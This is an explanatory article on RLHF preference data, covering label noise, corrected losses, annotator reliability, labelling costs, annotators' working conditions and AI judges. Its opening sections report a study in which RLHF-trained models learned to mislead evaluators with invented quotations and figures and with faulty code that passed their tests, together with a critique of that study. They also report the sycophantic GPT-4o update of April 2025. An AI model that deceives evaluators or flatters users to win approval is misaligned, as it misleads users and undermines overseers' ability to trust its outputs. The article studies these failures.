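After training, the models were barely more accurate, but people approved of their responses 6 to 14 percentage points more often. In the worst case, the evaluators' judgements were less accurate than random guessing. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the passages and spent slightly longer on the programs than before, so they were not making less effort. The trained model made up more convincing evidence. In one wrong answer, it invented quotations with figures for the economic benefits of free access to research, and the evaluator wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct. Its faulty programs were harder to read than before and could still pass every test the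 evaluators wrote.

Researchers disagree about how far this applies to ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the policy saw only the beginning of each passage during training. A language model estimated that this was too little to determine the answer in about 87% of cases. The reward models did not see the passage at all, so the reward did not depend on whether the answer was right. The policy therefore could not learn to answer correctly. About a third of the programming prompts were also cut short.

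When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and switched to a newer model, training with a Chatbot Arena reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two settings. They attribute the original effect to the missing text, but when they used the new model with the text still missing, accuracy no longer fell as reward rose, though it stayed near chance. The missing text therefore explains why the model did not learn, but does not by itself explain why it came to mislead people.

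Wen and colleagues replied, in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, that such truncation is common in training software, and that they had withheld the passage to imitate people with no time to check a long source. Some annotators do work this way, but the experiment therefore studied supervision by people who lacked the evidence, which the original paper did not make clear.

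On that narrower reading, the results still matter for tasks that annotators cannot check. An annotator who compares two legal analyses without reading the cases is in a similar position to a reward model that wasn't given the passage. Giving annotators the source and time to use it might help, but adding more annotators won't if they all lack the same evidence. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong responses misled people far less often.

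They also tried to use the model's internal activity to detect misleading responses. The method was almost perfect on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but little better than guessing on their own model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

User feedback misled the training of a commercial product in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update after users complained that the model had become too flattering. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A few days later, it explained that the update had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. According to a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the changes had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy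 in check.

OpenAI called this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own, so OpenAI's account does not show how much of the flattery came from the buttons.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!* (2025) reports that some testers found the model slightly "off" before release, but OpenAI went ahead with the update because trials with users had given good results. Those trials relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that had shaped the model. Someone whose bad business plan has just won praise has little reason to click thumbs-down until the plan fails, so the trials and the training could share an error and appear to confirm each other.

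A click from a pleased user differs from an annotator's comparison under written guidelines, and OpenAI said the older reward signal was the one restraining the flattery. It said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction and let people adjust the model's behaviour. It was still testing these fixes when it announced them.

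## How much does label noise harm the trained model?

In the simplest model of label noise, chance reverses each correct label with a fixed probability ε, whatever the prompt or the responses. A label is then right with probability a = 1 − ε. When a developer tests a reward model against such labels, the model matches a label if both are right or both are wrong. If the model's true accuracy is q, then:

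measured accuracy = q × a + (1 − q) × (1 − a)

Agreement of 73% between annotators implies that their accuracy, a, is 0.84. A perfect reward model would then score 84% when tested against their labels, and one that picks the better response 90% of the time would score 77%.

A developer can also solve the formula for q. If a is also 0.84 for InstructGPT's annotators, reward models that match 72.4% of those annotators' labels have a true accuracy of about 83%, roughly that of a single annotator. Noise also makes improvements look smaller, because each extra point of true accuracy raises measured accuracy by only 2a − 1 points, which is 0.68 here.

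These estimates assume that the model's mistakes are unrelated to the mistakes in the labels. A model that has learned the annotators' habits will score higher than its true accuracy warrants. In the extreme case, a model that reproduces every label scores 100%, but its true accuracy is 84%.

### When a model can be more accurate than its labels

A reward model can rank responses more accurately than the 84% ceiling on its test result suggests. Suppose a reward model trains on 1,000 similar pairs in which response B is better, and 840 of the labels favour B. The loss is lowest when the model gives B a probability of 0.84, which corresponds to a score gap of log(0.84/0.16), or 1.66. The 160 wrong labels narrow this gap, but the model still ranks B above A in all 1,000 pairs.

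Noise increases the amount of data needed. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, showed that a version of DPO that corrects for random flips needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as ordinary DPO needs with clean labels, where ε is the flip rate. For several flip rates, the table shows this multiple and the highest probability a model would learn for a response that everyone would choose if nobody made mistakes.

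| Labels reversed | Highest probability learnt | Score gap | Noisy comparisons needed per clean one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.6 |
| 16% | 0.84 | 1.66 | 2.2 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 1.10 | 4 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.85 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.41 | 25 |
| 45% | 0.55 | 0.20 | 100 |

More data can't fix labels that are usually wrong on a recognisable kind of pair. Suppose that labels are right 95% of the time on four-fifths of pairs, but only 40% of the time on the rest, perhaps because those pairs contain confident falsehoods. Average label accuracy is still 84%. With unlimited data, the model learns the right order for the first group and the wrong order for the second, so its true accuracy is 80%, lower than the annotators' 84%. Its accuracy measured against the annotators' labels is 88%, because it also predicts their mistakes.

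Errors that depend on the pair are not always this harmful. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) models annotators who make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality. Labels on such pairs favour the better response only slightly more often than chance, but ranking two almost equal responses wrongly does little damage. Bias towards whichever response comes first can also be managed, by randomising the order. If annotators are wrong 8% of the time when the first response is better and 24% when the second is better, random ordering gives every pair a flip rate of 16%. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves a more general result of this kind.

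### Experiments with added noise

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, reversed labels at random in four public datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They report that performance hardly changed until they had reversed 30 to 40% of labels. With 30% reversed, most models kept more than 90% of their best accuracy on test pairs.

That figure makes the loss look smaller than it is, because guessing already gets 50%. A model that falls from 75% accuracy to 67.5% keeps 90% of its accuracy but loses 30% of its advantage over guessing. Llama 2 7B did worst, keeping only 78.9% of its accuracy on HH-RLHF. If it began at 70%, it ended at about 55%. The reward models' probabilities moved towards 0.5 as noise increased, as the flip model predicts, so Shen and colleagues could reverse many labels before the models began to rank pairs in the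 wrong order.

In a newer experiment on HelpSteer2, *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced labels with arbitrary ones instead of reversing them. Accuracy on RewardBench fell from 84.3% with the original labels to 80.4% when a quarter were replaced, 75.7% when half were and 53.2% when all were. Reversing half the labels would leave nothing to learn, but replacing half adds less noise because some arbitrary labels are correct by chance.

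Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how label noise affects the trained policy. They trained a reward model with 11 billion parameters on human comparisons and treated its scores as the truth. They used a policy with 770 million parameters to generate eight responses to each prompt and grouped these into four pairs. They labelled the pairs from the reward model's scores, added between 5% and 50% noise, and trained the policy with DPO on summaries and on dialogue. They then measured the share of test prompts on which the reward model scored the trained policy's response higher than the starting model's.

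Below 30% noise, adding 10 percentage points of noise lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise, but at 50% it left the policy worse than the starting model.

Gao and colleagues compared three kinds of label noise: random flips, errors concentrated on close pairs, and errors from adding random noise to each response's score. At the same noise rate, all three did similar harm. None of the three made labels systematically wrong on one kind of pair, so the experiment doesn't show that the type of noise is unimportant in general. The researchers also tried two common defences. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't help, and a higher rate of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, made the results significantly worse.

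### Removing errors that are already there

Adding errors to a dataset shows what extra noise does, but not how much harm the existing errors cause. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) looked for existing errors in HH-RLHF by training ten reward models on the same labels in different random orders. For each pair, the researchers subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score and averaged the result across the ten models. The average was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, meaning the models gave the rejected response a higher score on average even after training on the label.

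Many pairs had an average gap close to zero. In one pair, with an average gap of 0.0027, a user asked for help with an outdoor running routine, and both responses only asked what kind of running or programme the user wanted.

As a check, the team had GPT-4 label a separate set of pairs. GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the original labels in the 500 pairs with the largest positive gaps, 54.4% where the gap was near zero, and 16.4% in the 500 with the most negative gaps. The team then trained new reward models on separate tenths of the training data. Models trained on the two tenths with the lowest gaps did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. Reversing the labels in the lowest two tenths made that data useful for training.

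This is good evidence that some HH-RLHF labels conflict with the rest of the data, but weaker evidence that those labels are mistakes. HH-RLHF combines judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, so a label based on the less common criterion could look like a mistake. GPT-4 may also share some of the reward models' biases.

*RLTHF* (2025) used a similar method with a single reward model, reversing 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in a dataset of Reddit summaries. On both datasets, DPO improved the policy more after these changes than with the original labels.

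The Fudan experiments also show that a noisy test set can mislead a developer. The ordinary reward model did better than the models trained on corrected labels when they were tested against the original labels. When they were tested against GPT-4's labels instead, the ordinary model's accuracy fluctuated, while the models trained on corrected labels were more stable and better overall. Wang and colleagues concluded that the ordinary model had learnt some of the noise in the original labels.

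### From the reward model to the policy

Training a policy to get high scores can magnify the reward model's mistakes. Suppose that each score is the sum of a response's true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If a model writes 16 responses and returns the highest-scoring one, that response's score is on average 2.5 points above the mean, of which 1.25 points are true quality and 1.25 are error.

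True quality still rises in this example. A systematic error can be worse, because the policy can learn to exploit it in every response. If the reward model gives extra points for sounding confident, training can make the policy's responses sound more and more confident until the damage outweighs any real improvement.

Wang and colleagues saw signs of this when they ran PPO without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. With the ordinary reward model, the policy's distance from the starting model and a measure of how predictable its text was both increased sharply late in training and fluctuated. With reward models trained on corrected or softened labels, the distance grew steadily. GPT-4 Turbo judged the resulting policies clearly better at responding to harmful prompts, but they improved less in helpfulness.

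Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a given number of comparisons can improve a policy. In their simplified model, responses have independent, normally distributed true rewards, and the average gain over the starting policy satisfies:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, M is the number of comparisons, K is the cap on the policy's KL divergence from the starting model, and p is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. Returns from adding comparisons diminish quickly. If p is 1 and K is large enough not to matter, increasing M from 10,000 to 100,000 raises the limit by about 11%. Raising K far beyond the logarithm brings no further benefit and risks letting the policy exploit errors in the reward model.

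The same upper limit applies with and without noise. With a small dataset, noise lowers the gain a developer can be sure of, but this loss provably becomes negligible as the dataset grows. In the construction used for the proof, annotators compare every response with many others, so individual mistakes average out.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of annotators and trained smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. The formula accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation in the gains, and its shape also fitted when they added noise to the labels. In both the theory and the test, the noise was independent between labels and affected close pairs most, so neither covers errors that annotators share.

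### Correcting the loss for flipped labels

A developer who knows the flip rate can change the loss to cancel the average effect of the flips. Let L(recorded) be the ordinary loss for the recorded label and L(reversed) the loss for the opposite label. Chowdhury and colleagues use:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × L(recorded) − ε × L(reversed)] / (1 − 2ε)

In the pair of summaries about the beach date, B scores one point above A. The ordinary loss is 0.31 if the label favours B and 1.31 if it favours A. With ε at 0.16, the corrected loss is 0.08 for a label favouring B and 1.55 for one favouring A. If B really is better, 84% of labels will favour B and 16% A, so the average corrected loss is 0.84 × 0.08 + 0.16 × 1.55 = 0.31, the same as the ordinary loss with a clean label. Without the correction, the average would be 0.47.

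Label smoothing uses the same two losses but adds them:

smoothed loss = (1 − ε) × L(recorded) + ε × L(reversed)

Smoothing limits how confident the model becomes in the recorded choice. With ε at 0.16, a label stops widening the gap between the two responses' scores once the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.84. The corrected loss instead trains the model more strongly towards every recorded choice, including the wrong ones, and relies on correct labels outnumbering wrong ones.

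In one test, Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier provided the true rewards. The researchers kept only pairs with a clear winner, then reversed 40% of the labels. The table gives the average true reward after training; the best models scored 0.99.

| Labels and loss | DPO | Reward model and PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, ordinary loss | 0.99 | 0.99 |
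| Noisy labels, ordinary loss | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Noisy labels, smoothed loss | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Noisy labels, corrected loss | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The corrected loss did best, but the researchers had created exactly the noise it assumes, at a rate they knew. They also tested it on HH-RLHF, assuming a flip rate of 10%. For Llama 2 7B, it improved the win rate over the starting model by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for ordinary DPO and 39.2% for the smoothed version.

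A single flip rate doesn't help when errors are systematic. In the earlier example, labels were right only 40% of the time on one-fifth of pairs. An ordinary model would give the better response in those pairs a probability of 0.40. With the flip rate ε set to the overall average of 0.16, the corrected model would give it (0.40 − 0.16)/0.68, or 0.35, making it more confident in the worse response. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate flip probability for each pair from its content. But without some trusted labels, it is hard to tell whether people are often wrong about a kind of pair or really prefer the response that the researcher thinks is worse.

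### Estimating each annotator's reliability

If several people judge each pair, a developer can estimate which annotators are more reliable without knowing any of the right answers. The usual method, expectation-maximisation, starts with a rough estimate of each annotator's accuracy and refines it repeatedly.

In the expectation step, the method uses these estimates to calculate how likely each answer is to be right. Suppose an annotator who is right 90% of the time chooses A, and two who are right 60% of the time choose B. If A and B were equally likely to be better beforehand, the weight for A is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144, and the weight for B is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability that A is better is therefore 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 80%, even though most votes went to B.

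In the maximisation step, the method updates each annotator's accuracy. On this pair, the first annotator gets credit for 0.8 of a correct answer and the other two get 0.2 each. Each annotator's new accuracy is their average credit over all the pairs they labelled. The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied this to MultiPref and HelpSteer2. For each possible correct answer (A, B or a tie), they estimated how often each annotator gives each of the three answers. This can reveal someone who chooses ties to avoid deciding. They dropped the pairs whose most probable answer was a tie, then gave more weight in training to pairs on which reliable annotators agreed. With the paper's standard settings and four equally reliable annotators, a unanimous pair gets a weight of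 0.88 and a three-to-one split gets 0.59.

The researchers added the method to DPO and two of its variants, SimPO and IPO. The table shows win rates in percent against GPT-4's answers, before and after adding it. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are adjusted for length.

| Data and training method | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5 7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen2.5 7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
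| MultiPref, DPO | 35.6 → 38.3 | 43.7 → 46.6 | 50.8 → 52.0 | 78.2 → 77.1 |
| MultiPref, SimPO | 60.5 → 63.3 | 36.1 → 37.6 | 73.1 → 80.1 | 82.8 → 85.2 |
| MultiPref, IPO | 42.0 → 42.9 | 51.9 → 53.1 | 54.6 → 55.8 | 81.3 → 80.9 |
| HelpSteer2, DPO | 28.8 → 31.8 | 35.0 → 36.7 | 44.3 → 46.4 | 74.8 → 76.9 |
| HelpSteer2, SimPO | 28.6 → 40.3 | 6.1 → 26.1 | 31.0 → 38.5 | 56.7 → 64.9 |
| HelpSteer2, IPO | 38.7 → 38.8 | 40.0 → 41.8 | 47.6 → 48.2 | 76.4 → 78.5 |

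Of the 24 results, 22 improved, mostly by less than 3 points. The largest gains came with SimPO on HelpSteer2, where ordinary training had badly damaged both models. Even after the improvement, Llama scored 26.1% on Arena-Hard, below the 36.9% it had scored before any preference training.

Estimating reliability improved the result more than weighting the pairs. For Llama trained with DPO on MultiPref, the Arena-Hard result was 46.6% with both parts, 45.4% without the weighting and 42.5% without the reliability estimates. Some of the benefit may come from discarding doubtful pairs, since the share of MultiPref pairs classified as ties rose from 12% under simple averaging to 29%. But removing pairs on which annotators had reported low confidence raised the Arena-Hard result only to 45.2%.

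The HelpSteer2 results are harder to interpret because the dataset doesn't identify its annotators. Huang and colleagues treated everyone listed first for a pair as one annotator, everyone listed second as another, and so on. The estimated reliabilities, which ranged from 0.48 to 0.70, therefore can't describe individual people. MultiPref does identify its annotators, but some got very low reliability scores because they had judged too few pairs for a stable estimate.

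The method also can't detect an error that most annotators share. If two annotators always believe confident falsehoods and a third doesn't, it will probably rate the third as the least reliable.

### Three judgements of one pair, or one judgement of three pairs

With money for three judgements, a developer can ask three people about the same pair or get one judgement on each of three pairs. If annotators are right 84% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of three is right with probability:

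0.84³ + 3 × 0.84² × 0.16 = 0.593 + 0.339 = 0.93

The flip rate falls from 16% to 7%, but the developer has only a third as many pairs. The two plans can be roughly compared using the formula from Chowdhury and colleagues, in which a label with accuracy a is worth about (2a − 1)² of a clean one.

| Accuracy of one judgement | Accuracy of a majority of three | Clean comparisons' worth: one pair judged three times | Clean comparisons' worth: three pairs judged once |
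|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 70% | 78% | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| 84% | 93% | 0.74 | 1.39 |
| 95% | 99% | 0.97 | 2.43 |

New pairs give the better result in every row. The calculation assumes that new pairs are as informative as the old ones, that writing the extra responses costs nothing, and that errors are random.

Part of the disadvantage comes from reducing three votes to one label, which hides whether the vote was unanimous. At this level of accuracy, a unanimous vote is right 99% of the time, while a two-to-one majority is right only 84% of the time, no better than a single judgement. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) showed that models can learn faster from all the individual labels if the developer has a good model of how people produce them. Combined labels are safer if that model is wrong.

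Most direct evidence on whether to buy more labels or better ones comes from other kinds of labelling. In *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, Khetan and Lipton (2017) proved that labelling many examples once is better than labelling fewer repeatedly when annotators' accuracy exceeds a threshold. They tested their method on two image datasets, one with simulated annotators and one with real crowdsourced labels. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) compared good labels at $1 each with less accurate ones at $0.10 on five classification tasks. Cheap labels alone were best for budgets up to $64, a mixture was best from $256 to $1,024, and good labels alone were best above that.

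In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), adding 12 million unchecked preference pairs hardly improved a reward model, whereas adding pairs selected and corrected by people and AI systems improved it steadily. The simple calculation can therefore greatly overstate the value of new pairs. The result doesn't settle whether to repeat human judgements, because the project's checks did much more than take a majority vote.

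Repeated judgements may be most useful for close pairs. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found that, for a fixed labelling budget, labelling pairs to which the current model gave similar scores improved the model most. But Gao and colleagues improved their policies by removing close pairs when these had the most errors, even though this discarded over half the data. The two results are compatible because the first experiment used a reward model whose labels counted as correct, so close pairs had no extra errors. Human annotators make more mistakes on close pairs, and a second or third opinion could make those pairs worth keeping.

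Repeated judgements are also useful for test sets, because label noise limits the accuracy a model can score, and adding more pairs doesn't raise that limit. If three annotators are each right 84% of the time, using their majority label raises the limit from 84% to 93%. A reward model with a true accuracy of 90% would then score 85% instead of 77%.

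## What does a comparison cost, and when can an AI label replace it?

Most of the cost of a comparison is the annotator's time. A developer can estimate the cost of each usable pair of responses with a simple formula:

cost per usable pair = (minutes per judgement / 60 × hourly pay × judgements per pair) / share of pairs kept + vendor's margin + management

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) reports that annotators took an average of 419 seconds to compare two long answers to a difficult question. At $31 an hour, one judgement costs about $3.60 and three of the same pair cost about $10.80. If the developer keeps 70% of the pairs after filtering, roughly the share that survived in HelpSteer2-Preference, wages come to about $15.50 per usable pair.

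Short conversations are much cheaper to judge. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people judged 100 items from each of two datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. They took 56 to 57 seconds per item on average, which costs about $0.49 at the same pay. Explaining their reasoning aloud afterwards took another four and a half to five minutes, so a judgement with an explanation cost about six times as much as one without. In *GDPval*, experts comparing professional work spent over an hour on each comparison on average.

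### What annotators earn and what developers pay

The $31 an hour figure comes from *AI Trainer Salary*, a page for job-seekers by Mercor, which recruits people to train AI models. Mercor compiled it in early 2026 from rates on the job sites Glassdoor, ZipRecruiter and Indeed. Dagens PS, a Swedish business news site, gives the same figure but credits Mercor, so it isn't independent confirmation.

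ZipRecruiter's *Professional Ai Trainer* listed average US pay of $27.04 in June 2026, and its *Ai Training Expert Jobs* listed $40.50. Neither figure is a clean measure of annotators' pay. The listings beside the first include a job running a company's "Workforce Training and Enablement", which appears to mean training staff rather than models.

A rate of $31 an hour may be too high for ordinary comparisons. Mercor's page lists general ranking and rating of AI responses as entry-level work at $12 to $25 an hour, and evaluation in a particular subject or language at $25 to $53. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America, a trade union, and the campaign group TechEquity, gives a median of $15 an hour from a survey of 160 US data workers, though the survey also covers other kinds of data work, such as rating search results.

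Experts earn far more. Dagens PS reports that they average $111 an hour according to Mercor's page for experts, and about $125 according to Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody. Mercor advertises $30 to $100 an hour in *Generalist Annotator* and $50 to $140 in *Expert Model Trainer*. Workers may not receive the advertised pay. Dagens PS cites a report by the Finnish broadcaster Yle about a company that promised Swedish-speaking annotators at least €26 an hour, while workers on LinkedIn described earning as little as €3.

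The table shows what each rate would mean for a comparison that takes 419 seconds.

| Pay figure | Hourly pay | Wages for one judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor, entry-level work | $12–25 | $1.40–2.91 |
| Communications Workers of America, survey median | $15 | $1.75 |
| ZipRecruiter, "professional AI trainer" | $27.04 | $3.15 |
| Mercor, average from job sites | $31 | $3.61 |
| ZipRecruiter, "AI training expert" | $40.50 | $4.71 |
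| Dagens PS, lawyers at Mercor | $60–150 | $6.98–17.46 |
| Dagens PS, average expert at Mercor | $111 | $12.92 |
| Dagens PS, doctors at Mercor | $110–250 | $12.80–29.10 |

These are wages, and the developer pays the vendor more. Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates that Mercor pays 60 to 70% of its gross revenue to contractors. On that estimate, a client pays $44 to $52 for an hour of work that earns the annotator $31. Public figures suggest this share is plausible. Mercor pays its contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That would be about $1.5 billion a year, or 73% of the roughly $2 billion in annualised revenue Mercor reached in June 2026.

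With Sacra's margin added, the usable pair that cost $15.50 in wages costs the developer $22 to $26. At $111 an hour, it would cost $79 to $92. The developer's own staff must also write instructions, check batches and deal with the vendor. The formula does not include the cost of writing prompts.

### Contracts and total spending

Lambert puts the price of a smaller contract for preference data, delivered over six weeks, at about $500,000. If 65% of this goes to annotators at $31 an hour, the contract buys about 10,500 hours of work, or 90,000 judgements at 419 seconds each. If each pair gets three judgements and 70% of pairs are kept, the developer ends up with about 21,000 usable pairs. The same contract with experts at $111 an hour would produce fewer than 6,000.

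Developers throw out more of the early batches, so the first usable pairs cost the most. If a developer keeps 40% of the pairs from the first two weeks and 85% from the next four, it keeps 70% overall, but each usable pair costs $27 in wages at the start and less than $13 later. A team that buys only one short contract therefore pays for the learning period without getting much of the benefit.

Lambert writes that vendors of preference data favour large or famous clients, and often discount the first batches to win more business. Some delivered what they had promised only after a customer threatened legal or financial action. He thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on data that they never use in a final model.

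Vendors' revenues show that developers now spend billions of dollars on human work. According to Dagens PS, Mercor's annualised revenue doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion in four months. bianet, a Turkish news site, also puts it at $2 billion in June, but at $760 million four months earlier. Dagens PS also reports that Surge AI, whose customers include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, has passed $1 billion in revenue. None of these totals separates comparisons from other work, such as writing questions and model answers, so they can't show whether spending on preference labels has risen or fallen.

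### Experts and written criteria

Much of the recent growth is in work by experts. Dagens PS reports that Mercor recruited 30,000 experts in 2025 and now has more than 100,000 doctors, lawyers, engineers and researchers in its network. Foody says AI companies want three to four times as much expert work as he can supply, though he has a commercial interest in saying so.

These experts often write medical cases, legal questions or mathematical problems hard enough to make a model fail, then correct its answer, rather than compare two finished responses. Lambert agrees that, apart from preferences, developers now use human data mainly for prompts and for tasks at the limit of what models can do. Experts also grade responses against rubrics, or written lists of criteria.

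Written criteria can be cheaper than comparisons because a developer can reuse them, while a comparison labels only one pair. If an expert spends an hour writing criteria for a question, and a language model then uses them to grade 1,000 responses, the expert's $111 comes to 11 cents per response. But the developer then depends on the model to apply the criteria as the expert meant them.

A hard question also loses much of its value once models can answer it. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who works for Surge AI, told reporters that he writes problems he is sure no model will solve within two years, then sees the latest version of ChatGPT answer them in half an hour. Finding work that only an expert can check may therefore get more expensive even if hourly pay stays the same.

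### Time limits and unpaid work

Annotators' working conditions affect how carefully they can judge. In the Communications Workers of America survey, more than half of the workers who were given an estimated time for each task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Some 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. Workers in the report also complained about unpaid training time. Mercor tells applicants to set aside two to three hours for onboarding and initial assessments, and Dagens PS describes complaints on Reddit about unpaid tests that lead to no work.

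Unpaid waiting lowers workers' effective hourly pay. Two-thirds of those surveyed spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. A worker who is paid $15 an hour for the median 29 hours a week and waits another eight hours unpaid earns $11.76 for each hour at the computer.

Highly paid contractors describe similar problems. A communications expert, whom bianet calls Victoria, said a client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over. The number of workers on the project tripled, and her hours fell from 20 a week to three in her last two weeks. Rubrics kept changing, and team leaders rarely answered questions about them. In April 2026, Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included unpaid waiting time and the misclassification of workers as contractors.

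None of this evidence measures the accuracy of labels. The survey is small and comes from a union that campaigns on the issue, and Victoria is one person. But pay rules could plausibly produce the errors described earlier. An annotator who needs seven minutes but loses the fee after five has a reason to skim, and may choose the longer or more confident response.

The formula from Chowdhury and colleagues gives a rough estimate of what a developer gains or loses by rushing annotators. Halving the time per judgement doubles the number of labels collected in the same total time. If careful annotators are right 84% of the time, the extra labels make up for the lost accuracy only if rushed annotators are right at least 74% of the time. This assumes that errors are random and not due to a shared bias, such as a preference for longer responses.

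### AI labels

The price of an AI label depends mainly on how much text the judge reads and writes. If a company charges $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, a judge that reads 4,000 tokens and writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning costs 4.5 cents. Asking again with the two responses in the opposite order brings the total to 9 cents, one-fortieth of the $3.60 for a human judgement. CH-Wang and colleagues used a language model to rewrite responses rather than judge them, and described the cost of those calls as negligible compared with that of human annotation.

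AI labels can still be expensive when a developer wants millions of them. *TaP* had 65 models answer each prompt, which gives 2,080 possible pairs per prompt. To save money, the researchers picked five varied responses, leaving ten pairs. Even then, judging every pair in both orders for 27,715 prompts takes about 550,000 calls. The researchers found GPT-4 too expensive for a second set of 50,929 prompts and used open models there instead.

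To check the AI labels, three doctoral students compared 300 pairs of responses, with ties allowed. The researchers measured how often the students agreed with each other and with six AI judges.

| | Lowest agreement | Highest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Two students | 76.7% | 80.0% |
| A student and an AI judge | 74.3% | 90.3% |
| Two AI judges | 89.6% | 96.0% |

GPT-4 agreed with the students 83.7% of the time on average, more often than the students agreed with each other (78.4%). This can happen if each student makes occasional mistakes that GPT-4 doesn't. If errors are independent and ties are ignored, the students would be about 88% accurate and GPT-4 about 95%.

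Those formulas also predict that GPT-4 would agree with the other AI judges at most about 90% of the time, but the actual average was 93%. This may be because the AI judges make some of the same mistakes, in which case a vote among six of them provides much less evidence than six independent opinions. But agreement would also be higher if some pairs were easier to judge than others. The responses came from models with between 0.5 billion and 236 billion parameters, so some pairs probably had an obvious winner.

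Agreement was lower on older datasets with human labels. In *RLTHF*, GPT-4o's labels matched the labels the researchers treated as human 74.7% of the time on HH-RLHF and 78.8% of the time on Reddit summaries. These judges are all older than the best models of 2026, and newer ones may do better.

AI judges are known to prefer longer answers, whichever answer comes first, and answers from models similar to themselves (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*). A developer can largely cancel the effect of order by asking twice with the order swapped and averaging the results, as the TaP researchers did, but this doesn't correct for length or similarity. Human annotators also favour long answers in many datasets, so an AI judge can agree with people partly because it has the same bias.

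### Sending the hardest pairs to people

A developer can use AI labels for most pairs and pay people to judge the rest. The benefit depends on which pairs people see. For example, an AI judge might label 10,000 pairs and get 75% right. If people check 1,000 pairs chosen at random, they fix about 250 errors and accuracy rises to 77.5%. If the developer can find 1,000 pairs on which the judge is wrong 60% of the time, the same work fixes 600 errors and accuracy rises to 81%.

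Deciding which pairs go to people and which go to an AI judge is often called routing. One possible rule is to send a pair to people when several AI judges disagree about it. That would catch doubtful cases, but not errors that all the judges make.

RLTHF finds likely errors with a reward model instead:

1. A language model labels every pair, using a description of the task, the user's principles and a few examples.
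2. The developer trains a reward model on these labels, then sorts the pairs by the score of the labelled winner minus the score of the loser.
3. Pairs with a large positive gap probably have correct labels, so the developer keeps them. Pairs with a very negative gap probably have the wrong label, so the developer reverses it without asking anyone.
4. People label pairs from just above that group, where the reward model disagrees with the AI label or finds little difference.
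5. The developer trains a new reward model on the human labels and the safest AI labels, leaving out the doubtful ones in between. Each human label appears several times, so that the far more numerous AI labels don't drown it out.
6. After several rounds, the last reward model labels the whole dataset.

On HH-RLHF, human labels for 6% of the data raised accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. On Reddit summaries, human labels for 7% of the data raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. When the researchers repeated the process five times without human labels, accuracy on HH-RLHF rose only from 75.0% to 75.7%. It also never rose above 76% when they added human labels but neither repeated those labels nor left out the doubtful AI labels.

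The researchers then trained policies with DPO on each set of labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared their responses with those of the starting model.

| Labels used for training | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

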